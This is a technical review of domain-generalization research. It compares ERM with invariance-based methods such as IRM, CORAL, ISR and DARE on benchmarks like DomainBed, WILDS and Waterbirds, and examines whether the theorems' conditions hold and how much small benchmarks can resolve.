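DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier published averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. This comparison favours ERM, since most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. They credit the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and say that the result doesn't refute the earlier methods, which might improve with the same changes. The result does show that a new method can appear to beat ERM simply because it is compared with an old ERM score.

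The way a model is selected can also create an apparent gain. On TerraIncognita, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with oracle selection, which uses the test domain. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains could report a 5.5-point gain even if the two algorithms were identical. Some papers before DomainBed did not describe how they chose their hyperparameters, so readers could not rule this out.

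### ERM++: tuning more of the training process

DomainBed tuned the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept its default values for these and tuned other parts of training instead. With a ResNet-50, their version of ERM averaged 68.9% on the five datasets without digits, compared with 64.2% for the ERM baseline they cite. (Their abstract speaks of an improvement of "over 5%", but the difference is 4.7 points.)

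They measured each ingredient by removing it from the full recipe.

| Ingredient | What it does | Average without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | Trains until validation accuracy stops improving, lowers the learning rate tenfold, and stops at the third plateau | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Full data | Retrains on the training and validation images together once the training length is set | 67.7 | 1.2 |
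| Initialization | Starts from ImageNet weights trained to give consistent predictions for distorted copies of an image (AugMix) | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Weight averaging | Averages the network's weights over the course of training | 65.9 | 3.0 |
| Batch normalization | Lets the network update its normalization statistics during fine-tuning | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| Warm start | Fits the new last layer before fine-tuning the rest | 68.7 | 0.2 |

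The losses add up to 6.8 points, more than the total gain, so the ingredients' effects partly overlap. Retraining on the full data matters most on DomainNet, where it added 5 points. The figure for weight averaging is slightly uncertain because the five scores published for that row average 63.9%, not the reported 65.9%. The PACS score of 72.3% is probably a misprint for 82.3%.

ERM++ uses the domain labels, which the invariance theorems depend on, only to draw equal batches from each domain. Other methods also gain less over ERM++ than over the older ERM. DIWA, which averages many separately trained networks, gained 3.8 points over the older ERM and 0.4 over ERM++. MIRO, which keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, gained 1.7 and 0.5 points respectively.

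However, ERM++ benefited from newer starting weights. With the older weights it averaged 67.6%, slightly below the 68.1% of the best combination of earlier methods. Teterwak and colleagues also picked the AugMix weights after comparing four sets on the benchmark itself, so test results influenced the recipe. One of the other sets had higher ImageNet accuracy than AugMix but averaged only 62.3% on the benchmark, compared with 68.4% for AugMix.

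### WILDS and the cost of a penalty

Published results on the WILDS benchmark, whose shifts include new hospitals, camera locations and regions, also favoured ERM. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) reports that ERM did better than CORAL out of distribution on seven of nine problems, although CORAL had the smaller generalization gap (the difference between performance on familiar and unfamiliar domains) on seven of nine.

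Sener and Koltun explain this by writing the error on an unseen domain as the error on the seen domains plus the gap between the two. If CORAL's penalty narrows the gap by one point but raises the error on seen domains by two, the error on the unseen domain is one point higher than with no penalty. They call the increase in error on seen domains excess risk.

Their remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models that already minimize the training loss. In practice, each training step may depart from the ERM step by an amount that shrinks during training. They tested this on seven WILDS datasets. Higher is better on every measure in the table.

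| Dataset and measure | Seen domains: ERM | Seen: CORAL | Seen: CORAL, constrained | Unseen domains: ERM | Unseen: CORAL | Unseen: CORAL, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 47.0 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (average precision) | 27.8 | 18.4 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | 58.3 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
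| Amazon (10th-percentile accuracy) | 57.3 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Py150 (accuracy) | 75.4 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| PovertyMap (worst-case correlation) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On OGB-MolPCBA, a set of molecules, CORAL scored about nine points lower than ERM on both seen and unseen domains, as the explanation predicts. The explanation doesn't fit the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, where CORAL did better than ERM on seen hospitals but almost 11 points worse on unseen ones. The scores on unseen hospitals are noisy, with a standard deviation above six points for both methods.

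The constraint improved CORAL on every dataset. Sener and Koltun write that constrained CORAL beats ERM on six of the seven, but in their scores it does so on five, since it was 0.1 points behind on Amazon. On DomainBed, the constraint raised CORAL's average from 67.5% to 68.2%, while ERM averaged 66.6% in the set of results they use. The constraint slows training because it needs a separate gradient for every domain in a batch. On FMoW, an epoch took 41 minutes instead of 9.

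Sener and Koltun's remedy also assumes that one model can be optimal on seen and unseen domains together, which conflicts with the Gaussian model behind IRM and ISR. In the Gaussian model, the invariant predictor has a higher training error than ERM's solution, so a constraint that forbids excess risk would exclude the invariant predictor, even though it is the right choice according to the theorems. They acknowledge that their method doesn't address such cases.

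### Does model complexity explain the differences?

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offer a rival explanation: what matters is how complex a predictor each method produces, and the particular kind of invariance matters little. They assume that domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains. With n training domains of m examples each, a loss between 0 and 1, and a class F of possible predictors, the expected loss on a new domain is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

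training loss + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors in F can fit random labels. Learning from a single domain involves only one such term. The additional term, R_n, depends on the number of domains. Because that number is small, a model can overfit to the training domains as well as to the training examples. The best model for a new domain should therefore be simpler than the best model for the training domains.

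The bound can't guarantee anything on DomainBed, because with three training domains and δ = 0.05 its last term alone is about 2.4, and the loss never exceeds 1. That term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains. The theorem motivates the hypothesis, but evidence for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

In the clearest experiment, Li and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen features from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and varied one regularization setting over a wide range. On all the datasets they tried, the best setting for an unseen domain gave stronger regularization than the best setting for the seen ones. They then compared two ways of choosing the setting without test data. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out domains for the larger DINO model.

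| Dataset | Validation on held-out training domains | Validation on familiar domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

Holding out whole domains for validation gave better results, the opposite of DomainBed's finding. Li and colleagues attribute this to DomainBed's sparse search, which tried only 20 random settings of several interacting hyperparameters. The contradiction is also smaller than DomainBed's overall averages suggest, because most of ERM's 3.2-point loss under leave-one-domain-out validation came from Colored MNIST. On the five datasets without digits, the loss was 0.9 points. For a last-layer method with one or two hyperparameters, validation on held-out domains looks like the better choice.

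To explain the differences between algorithms, the team trained small two-layer networks on frozen ResNet-18 features with eight methods, including ERM, IRM and CORAL, and measured each network's complexity. Accuracy on unseen domains tended to be highest at intermediate complexity. Stopping ERM at different times produced similar ranges of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy varying by about 6 points on PACS. These results are consistent with the team's hypothesis but don't establish it. A stronger test would check whether any method still has an advantage at equal complexity.

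The two explanations overlap, because a penalty that raises training error and narrows the gap acts as a regularizer. They differ in whether the penalty has any further effect. The gains from constrained training suggest that it might, but Sener and Koltun did not compare constrained training with ERM at matched complexity.

### Results from 2026

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond photographs to data that combine sources such as video, sound and vibration. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods, using training-domain validation throughout. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but their scores vary more than that description suggests.

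| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound (EPIC-Kitchens) | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 5.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound (HAC) | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 2.0 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound (HUST) | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 8.3 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 1.0 |

Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage over ERM. But seven of the eight beat ERM on the kitchen and motor data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many of these methods mainly balance the contributions of video and sound, a problem that single-image benchmarks don't have, so their success is weak evidence about invariance across domains. Their success is also hard to predict, since MBCD was best on the kitchen data and worst on the motor data, where it scored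 below ERM.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities from a phone's motion sensors. They tested twelve alternatives to the ERM objective, which rarely beat it consistently. Changing the network's architecture helped more, and combining changes often worked better than any single change.

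Model selection remained a bottleneck. For the most complex combinations, choosing the stopping point by validation on the training domains achieved 53% of the gain available from the ideal stopping point when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

Some researchers still claim clear gains from theory. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks for a method based on a new risk bound. The bound adds two terms to the training risk, one for changes in class frequencies and one for the distance between each class's features in different domains. To make the distance trainable, the paper bounds it by an alignment loss plus other terms, including the diameter of the feature space. But the distance cannot exceed that diameter, so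 the inequality holds whatever the alignment loss is, and only the experiments, not the theorem, can support the method's advantage.

### How small an effect four datasets can resolve

Even a careful study of these benchmarks can leave considerable uncertainty. In October 2026, Gupta and Sethi published a controlled evaluation of six training conditions on four datasets, with four held-out domains per dataset and four random seeds per domain, for a total of 384 runs. Their full method, which rescales each domain's features by a single number, scored below ERM by 1.01 points on PACS, 0.77 on VLCS, 1.69 on OfficeHome and 2.96 on TerraIncognita. The mean difference was −1.61 points, with a 95% interval from −3.17 to −0.04.

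Although the interval excludes zero, Gupta and Sethi don't claim a difference. The interval assumes that effects on different datasets follow a normal distribution, which four values are too few to check. Their main test avoids this assumption by calculating how often random signs would give a result as extreme as the one observed. Four effects can have 16 patterns of signs, and in two of them all four signs agree. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, however large the effects are. Correcting for two hypotheses raises it to 0.25. Even without that correction, a study would need at least six datasets, with all effects in the same direction, to get a p-value below 0.05.

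More seeds would do little to reduce the uncertainty, which comes mostly from differences between datasets. With this much variation, the average effect has to exceed about 1.6 points before the interval excludes zero. The interval is narrower when the effect varies less across datasets. For separate scales against one shared scale, it ran from −0.53 to 0.27.

The same calculation on the DomainBed scores under training-domain validation, using the five datasets without digits, gives an interval of about −0.6 to 1.2 points for CORAL minus ERM and about −4.4 to 1.9 for IRM minus ERM. These results are compatible with a useful gain for CORAL, and with either a gain or a large loss for IRM. A tie with ERM therefore does not prove equivalence, which requires the whole interval to fall within a fixed margin. Gupta and Sethi showed equivalence between separate and shared scales, with a margin of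 one point, when they used training-domain validation to choose the stopping point, but the interval at the final training step was too wide.

Implementation details can also matter as much as the method. One of the six conditions used the new method's training loop but switched off its learned scales and additional losses. It averaged 1.65 points below ERM, about the same deficit as the full method. The loop updates the network's normalization statistics six times per step instead of once and limits the size of the gradients, and these or similar differences probably account for most of the deficit. A difference of this size between two published methods may likewise have little to do with the ideas behind them.

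### Methods missing from the comparisons

DomainBed's first release and the later image comparisons in ERM++ mostly test methods that change how a whole network is trained, often by adding a penalty. They do not include ISR, DARE or IFM. IRM has a theorem, but it doesn't cover the version tested, which used a non-linear network and a penalty in place of the exact constraint. IRM's large deficit on DomainNet also disappeared on frozen features.

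Last-layer methods such as DARE can also be fitted to the features of a better-trained network. On OfficeHome, DARE gained 2.2 points over reweighted ERM with networks that used neither weight averaging nor retraining on the full data. ERM++ reached 74.7% on that dataset, 7.1 points above the older ERM. DARE's gain might shrink on features from an ERM++ network as much as the gains of DIWA and MIRO did.

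## Whether the training data meet the conditions of the theorems

On public benchmarks, simpler methods have mostly matched or beaten the methods with guarantees. But the guarantees apply only when the data meet certain conditions, and the benchmarks violate several of them. The papers that introduced the methods do not check the conditions one by one, so the verdicts in this table come from comparing the stated conditions with the published make-up of the datasets.

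| Condition | What the benchmarks supply | Met? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environments than spurious dimensions (IRM, ISR-Mean) | Two on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI; three for training on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome | Only if the spurious features shift along one line or within one plane | ISR-Mean can remove one or two directions |
| Spurious means that change sign with the label | On Waterbirds, both kinds of bird appear on the same two backgrounds | No | ISR-Mean deletes one attribute direction |
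| The same label proportions in every environment | Waterbirds are 85% of the birds on water and 1.6% of those on land | No | A classifier that uses the background can satisfy the IRM constraint |
| Unlimited data in each environment | 56 images in the smallest Waterbirds group | No | Noisy covariances, and classifiers that fit the training set perfectly |
| Linear, injective mixing | Frozen features of a non-linear network | Unknown | Deleting directions may leave spurious information behind |
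| Gaussian features | ResNet-50 features, which are never negative | No | Little effect on finding directions, but the final classifier may not be optimal |
| One variance for all spurious features, different in each environment (ISR-Cov) | Nothing in the training of a network enforces it | Probably not | ISR-Cov misses directions in which only the mean moves |
| Features with the same distribution within a class everywhere | True of the bird cut-outs in Waterbirds, doubtful for photographs and sketches | In part | Without such features, no direction is safe to keep |
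| Domain differences that whitening can undo (DARE) | Separate classifiers for each domain agree more after whitening | In part | Realigned features can still mislead in a new domain |

### What two or three environments can reveal

ISR-Mean finds at most E − 1 directions from E environments. That is one direction on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which have two environments each, and two on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, which have three training domains. The multi-class version finds up to k(E − 1) directions for k classes, or 14 on PACS (7 classes), 10 on VLCS (5 classes) and 130 on OfficeHome (65 classes). Many of the 130 would be noisy, because OfficeHome has only about 60 images per class and domain. The guarantee fails if the features have more spurious dimensions than the method can find, and nobody knows how many of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature dimensions are spurious.

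A short calculation, which Wang and colleagues do not make, shows when removing only these directions is enough. Let p be a direction that ISR-Mean keeps, so that p·B(μ_e − μ̄) = 0 for every training environment. In a test environment with spurious mean μ_test, the average of p·x for class y is

y(p·Aμ_c + p·Bμ_test).

If μ_test is a combination of the training means with weights that sum to one, then p·B(μ_test − μ̄) is also zero, and the average is the same as in training. Two environments are therefore enough when all the spurious means, including the test mean, lie on a line, and three are enough when they lie on a plane, however many spurious features there are. The line need not pass through the origin, because a spurious component that never changes does no harm.

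If the test mean lies off the line or plane, the training domains contain no information about the missing direction. Suppose the means of four domains were independent draws from a spherical Gaussian in m dimensions. The plane through three of them would then account for, on average, 2/m of the squared distance from their centre to the fourth, or 2% in 100 dimensions. Real domains may vary mostly in a few directions, which would raise the share. But in PACS, the photographs, paintings and cartoons are usually in colour and the sketches are not, so the shift to sketches probably includes a direction in which the training domains hardly differ.

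### How IRM fails when environments are few

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM can prefer a purely spurious predictor when there are at most d_s environments. Their proof uses a unit vector p for which p·μ_e = σ_e² μ̃, with the same μ̃ in every training environment. The best coefficient for the feature p·z_e is then 2μ̃ in all of these environments, so the feature satisfies the IRM constraint. When the classes are equally common, this feature alone predicts better than the invariant predictor in any environment where σ_e μ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c.

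An example that is not in their paper shows how the number of environments affects the spurious feature's accuracy below the threshold. Let all variances be 1, let ‖μ_c‖ be 1, and let the spurious means be orthogonal to one another, each with length 2. Then μ̃ = 2/√E. With three environments, the spurious feature has a training accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for the invariant features. With four environments the two are equally accurate, and with five the spurious feature's accuracy drops to 81.4%. Adding environments thus makes the spurious feature less predictive even when there are too few for the guarantee, although the best IRM solution will still use it alongside the invariant features.

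The original IRM paper required more environments, roughly d − r + d/r for d observed features and a learned representation of rank r, or about 1,970 for 2,048 features and a rank of 100. Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered the requirement to d_s + 1. Their negative results also cover later variants, such as those that penalize differences in risk between environments. Wang and colleagues cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) for a similar result in a different simple model, where the number of environments must also grow linearly with d_s.

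Non-linear mixing allows a worse failure, in which a predictor looks invariant near the training environments and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues give bounds on this failure, and plausible values for them are three training environments and 2,000 spurious features of variance 1. With these values, the predictor can differ from the invariant one on fewer than one in 10²⁷ training examples, too few for any realistic dataset to reveal. Yet it matches ERM on about 97% of examples from a test environment whose mean is far enough away, which requires a distance of at least about 3.2 times the typical distance between an example's spurious features and their own mean.

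A linear classifier on frozen features can't represent such a predictor, which must switch between two rules. Last-layer methods avoid this failure, but their guarantees depend on the mixing being linear.

### On Waterbirds, the environment is the background

In the Gaussian model, the spurious features have mean yμ_e, so their relationship to the label depends on the environment. For Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues define the environment as the background itself, so every image in the water environment shows water, whichever bird is in front of it. The background features therefore have mean ν_water in that environment and ν_land in the other, regardless of the label. The ISR papers do not work out the consequences of this difference.

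Within either environment, the background carries no information about the bird. It helps predict the label only in the pooled data, because the proportion of waterbirds differs between environments. Sagawa and colleagues count 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water in the training set, and 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land. The odds of a waterbird are therefore (1,057/184)/(56/3,498) ≈ 359 times as high on water as on land. A model trained by ERM can use this difference by adding ln 359, or about 5.9, to the log-odds of a waterbird whenever the background is water. In the Gaussian model, the share of positive labels, η, is the same in every environment, so this difference cannot occur.

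The other two datasets have the same structure. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

With this choice of environment, IRM's constraint rules out a classifier that ignores the background and allows one that relies on it. A classifier that uses only the bird needs an intercept 5.9 higher on water than on land to be optimal in both environments, so it violates the constraint. If the representation also identifies the background, one classifier can supply the right intercept in each environment and satisfy the constraint. This may partly explain why IRM did so much worse than reweighting on Waterbirds in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Environments with different proportions of matched and mismatched birds would suit IRM better.

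ISR-Mean copes better because it compares images of one class. The difference between the mean features of waterbirds on water and on land is

δ = B(ν_water − ν_land),

which is a single direction even if the background affects hundreds of features. Deleting it gives every remaining linear score the same mean on both backgrounds within a class. The test set contains the same two backgrounds, so no unseen environment can reveal a further direction. ISR-Mean therefore works here as a way to delete one known attribute, and the theorem's count of spurious dimensions plays no part.

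Even a perfect deletion does not correct the class imbalance. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, so in this simplified model the refitted classifier has an intercept of ln(1,113/3,682), or about −1.2, which favours landbirds. Reweighting removes this bias, which may help explain why combining reweighting with ISR-Mean worked best on CLIP's features.

To check which description fits, one can compare how the mean frozen features shift from land to water backgrounds for waterbirds and for landbirds. If the background has the same effect on both birds, the two shifts should point in the same direction. In the Gaussian model with means yμ_e, they should point in opposite directions. If they are at any other angle, the background and the bird interact in the features, and deleting one direction will not be enough.

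### Comparison with linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit features so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute, such as gender. It is enough to make the mean features equal for all values of the attribute. For any convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(w·x + b, a)] ≥ Σ_a P(a) ℓ(w·E[x | a] + b, a),

where a is the attribute. If E[x | a] is the same for every a, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear classifier can do better than ignoring x.

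Unlike such erasure, ISR-Mean takes the means within one class. This matters a lot on Waterbirds, where the share of waterbirds is 0.84 higher on water than on land. Let c be the difference between the mean features of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background. The overall difference between the mean features of the two backgrounds is then δ + 0.84c. Erasure on the raw training data would delete this mixture of background and bird features.

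Any linear score that survives can be scaled so that landbirds on land average 0 and waterbirds on land average 1. The overall means on the two backgrounds are then equal only if waterbirds on water average 0.16 and landbirds on water average −0.84. A water background therefore lowers the average score of both kinds of bird by 0.84, toward the landbird side. ISR-Mean avoids this problem because the bird's contribution cancels within a class. If the four groups were balanced first, both methods would remove δ.

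### Covariances from 56 images

A covariance matrix estimated from n images has rank at most n − 1, so the 56 waterbirds on land give a matrix of rank at most 55 in 2,048 dimensions. If ISR-Cov compares waterbirds, its other covariance matrix comes from 1,057 images and has rank at most 1,056. The difference between the two matrices then has rank at most 1,111, so at least 937 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. ISR-Cov would keep the corresponding directions as invariant only because the waterbird images do not vary in them.

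The non-zero eigenvalues are no more reliable. Suppose the true variance is v in every direction on both backgrounds, so the covariances are identical. The 55 non-zero eigenvalues of the smaller group's estimated covariance would then lie between about 26v and 50v, according to random matrix theory. ISR-Cov would therefore treat 55 directions as strongly spurious when none are.

Dimension reduction is therefore essential to ISR-Cov. Reducing the features to fewer than 56 dimensions solves the rank problem, but the covariance estimates are still noisy. With 20 dimensions and a true variance of v in each, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.16v to 2.6v, and with five dimensions from about 0.5v to 1.7v. Even a single variance has a relative standard error of 19% with 56 images. In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues don't state how many dimensions they kept for Waterbirds. ISR-Cov's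 good results on ERM features suggest that they kept few enough to limit the noise, or that the covariances differ strongly in a few directions.

Estimating means takes less data. The noise in the difference between two group means has an expected squared length of T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where T is the total variance within a group. This is 0.019T for waterbirds and 0.006T for landbirds, whose smaller group has 184 images. Landbirds are therefore the better class to compare if the user expects the background to affect both birds alike. However, the algorithm compares only the class labelled +1, and the 2022 paper does not specify which bird that is.

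### When fitting the training data prevents invariance

Finite data also cause trouble in the final fit. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that a classifier which fits its training data perfectly can be unable to achieve invariance, even when an invariant classifier exists and fits the same data. Their model has two training environments and one spurious direction:

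x | y ~ N(yμ_c + yθμ_s, σ²I).

The vectors μ_c and μ_s are at right angles, and θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in one training environment and θ₂ in the other. The robust error of a linear classifier w is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1. For a given θ, the error is

Q((w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s)/(σ‖w‖)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as a positive w·μ_c, then setting θ to −1 makes the classifier wrong at least half the time.

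The theorem says that for suitable signal strengths and a large enough number of dimensions, three things hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm reaches any robust error the user asks for.
- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data.
- Any learned classifier that separates the training data by more than a chosen margin has a robust error of at least one half.

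The margin can be arbitrarily small. The directions μ_c and μ_s are random, so in high dimensions a learner gains almost nothing from any part of w that is not a weighted sum of training examples. To fit every example in the larger environment, w has to give those examples enough total weight, which also adds their spurious signal to w. The vector μ_c would separate the data without any spurious signal, but no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the many other vectors that separate the data.

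The result is narrower than the paper's general conclusions suggest. It covers any pair of large enough samples if the spurious correlation weakens or vanishes in the second environment. It covers a full reversal (θ₂ = −1) only if the second sample is no larger than N₁²γ²/288, where N₁ is the size of the first sample and γ is the margin. Since γ can be at most 1/(4√N) for N examples in total, this requires the first sample to be at least 4,608 times as large as the second. Constants in such proofs are often loose, so the effect may well occur in less extreme cases.

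The theorem also shows that the guarantee for ISR-Mean doesn't carry over to finite data. Its model has one spurious dimension and two environments, which is exactly what ISR-Mean needs with unlimited data. But with finite data and enough dimensions, ISR-Mean has a robust error of at least one half if its final classifier separates the training set by the margin. Wald and colleagues point out that the guarantees for ISR and IFM assume infinite data, but they don't describe this case explicitly. A weight penalty or a low-dimensional projection can keep ISR-Mean from separating the data, and Wang and colleagues used both.

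IRM's practical penalty does not rule out a classifier that fits every training example, because multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number drives the gradient of the logistic loss, and therefore the penalty, toward zero. Wald and colleagues prove that on separable data the penalty also favours large margins. In their simulations, with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other, IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO and two other methods were clearly more robust than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all five methods fit the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached ERM's.

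The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by imposing invariance only when it chooses two weights. It first fits one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose a weight for each classifier's score, so that the positive class has the same average combined score in both environments. For example, if θ is 1 in one environment and ½ in the other, weights of −½ and 1 cancel the spurious signal and keep half of the invariant one.

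Wald and colleagues tried a version of this on Waterbirds. They fitted logistic regressions to random features computed from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, and added a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between the two backgrounds. For a single classifier, the penalty reduced the difference only up to about 1,000 features. Beyond that point, the classifier fit the training set perfectly and the penalty had no effect. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

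The experiment supports the claim about perfect fitting, but it doesn't test the theorem's algorithm, because both stages used the whole training set. It also didn't include ISR. A ResNet-50 has about twice the number of features at which the penalty stopped working, although that number will vary with the features and the number of images.

### Linearity, normality and invariant features

A ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero before averaging them in its last hidden layer, so the resulting features are never negative and can't be Gaussian. This matters less than it might seem, because ISR-Mean finds its directions from means alone and ISR-Cov from covariances alone. The Gaussian assumption matters only in the last step, where it makes a linear classifier the best one for the remaining features. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise note that their argument for non-linear mixing would work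 for any distribution concentrated closely enough around its mean.

The condition that mixing is linear matters more. If a water background changed how strongly a network responds to a bird's shape, the features would contain products of bird and background terms. Subtracting a fixed background direction would not remove those products. Wang and colleagues report accuracy after applying ISR to hidden layers, but they do not report measuring directly whether the mixing is linear.

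ISR-Cov makes the strongest assumption about form, that all spurious features have the same variance. Its small gain on CLIP's features is indirect evidence that this assumption fails for them. DARE's checks are the most direct measurements on real features, and they only partly support its model, since whitening made the domains' classifiers more similar but did not reliably raise accuracy.

Whether invariant features exist depends on how the data were produced. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so within each class the cut-out birds have the same distribution on land and water. A network's features for the bird may still change with the background. CelebA was not built this way, and blond men may differ from blond women in hair length and style, which a hair-colour classifier might use. Sketches mostly lack the colours and textures that help identify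 an animal in a photograph, so a strict search for features with identical distributions could discard much of what a classifier needs.

### Gains and failures outside the theorems

The theorems establish that the conditions are sufficient for success, but not that they are necessary. ISR-Mean improves ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though the dataset violates at least four of the conditions, because the direction it deletes happens to be the shortcut and the test set has the same backgrounds as the training set. The gain is evidence that deleting that direction helps on Waterbirds, but not that ISR-Mean would work on a third background, which domain generalization would require.

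A failure also has several possible explanations. When DARE scored 3.6 points below ERM on LabelMe, the features may not have fit the model, the covariance estimates may have been too noisy, or the guarantee may have been too weak to imply a gain over ERM. None of these explanations contradicts the theorem, but the result is still a reason against using DARE on similar data, because a guarantee has little practical value if users can't tell when its conditions hold.

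Researchers can test whether an implementation behaves as the theorem predicts by running it on data built to meet the theorem's conditions, such as the Linear Unit-Tests. A theorem can be wrong only if its statement or proof contains a mistake, as DARE's claim of minimax optimality appears to, and finding such a mistake requires checking the algebra rather than running benchmarks.

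## Whether benchmark scores reward ignoring spurious features

A method that removes spurious features can raise a benchmark score only if using those features lowers accuracy in the test domain. Under many shifts, a spurious feature becomes less predictive of the label but still helps. A classifier that uses it can then beat an invariant predictor that ignores it, even if the invariant predictor satisfies the theorems' guarantees.

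### When a weakened shortcut is worth keeping

Suppose the data have one invariant feature, with mean y in every domain, and one spurious feature, with mean y in training and ty in the test domain. Both have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. ERM gives the two features equal weight, so its test accuracy is Φ((1 + t)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A predictor that uses only the invariant feature has an accuracy of 84.1% in every domain.

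| Strength t of the spurious feature in the test domain | ERM | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 (uninformative) | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

Ignoring the spurious feature starts to pay when t falls below 0.41. It doesn't take a reversal, but it does take a large change. If the spurious mean in training is r times the invariant mean, the break-even point is

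t = 1/(1 + √(1 + r²)),

which is always below one half. In this model, then, a shortcut that keeps at least half of its strength is always worth using. A stronger shortcut has to weaken further before it becomes a liability: with r = 3, the break-even point is 0.24.

### Accuracy on the line

Across many models and shifts, accuracy on data from the training distribution predicts accuracy on shifted data very well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to vision transformers, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. It transformed both accuracies with the inverse normal CDF, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The transformed points fell close to a straight line on most of the shifts studied.

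| Training data | Test data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

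Longer training, more data and different hyperparameters moved models along the line relating accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, but not off it. Models were still less accurate on unfamiliar data. Those that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, so a method has little chance of gaining accuracy elsewhere by giving it up in training domains.

Miller and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a Gaussian model. The class means in training are yμ with standard deviation σ. In the test domain, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ,

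Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(training-domain accuracy),

with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy in training gets about 87.5% in the test domain, and one with 90% gets about 81.5%.

The result assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. A reversed shortcut violates this assumption because the test mean moves along a direction that classifiers have learned to use. The theorem therefore explains the line for shifts unrelated to what the model has learned, but doesn't cover the shifts that IRM and ISR were designed for.

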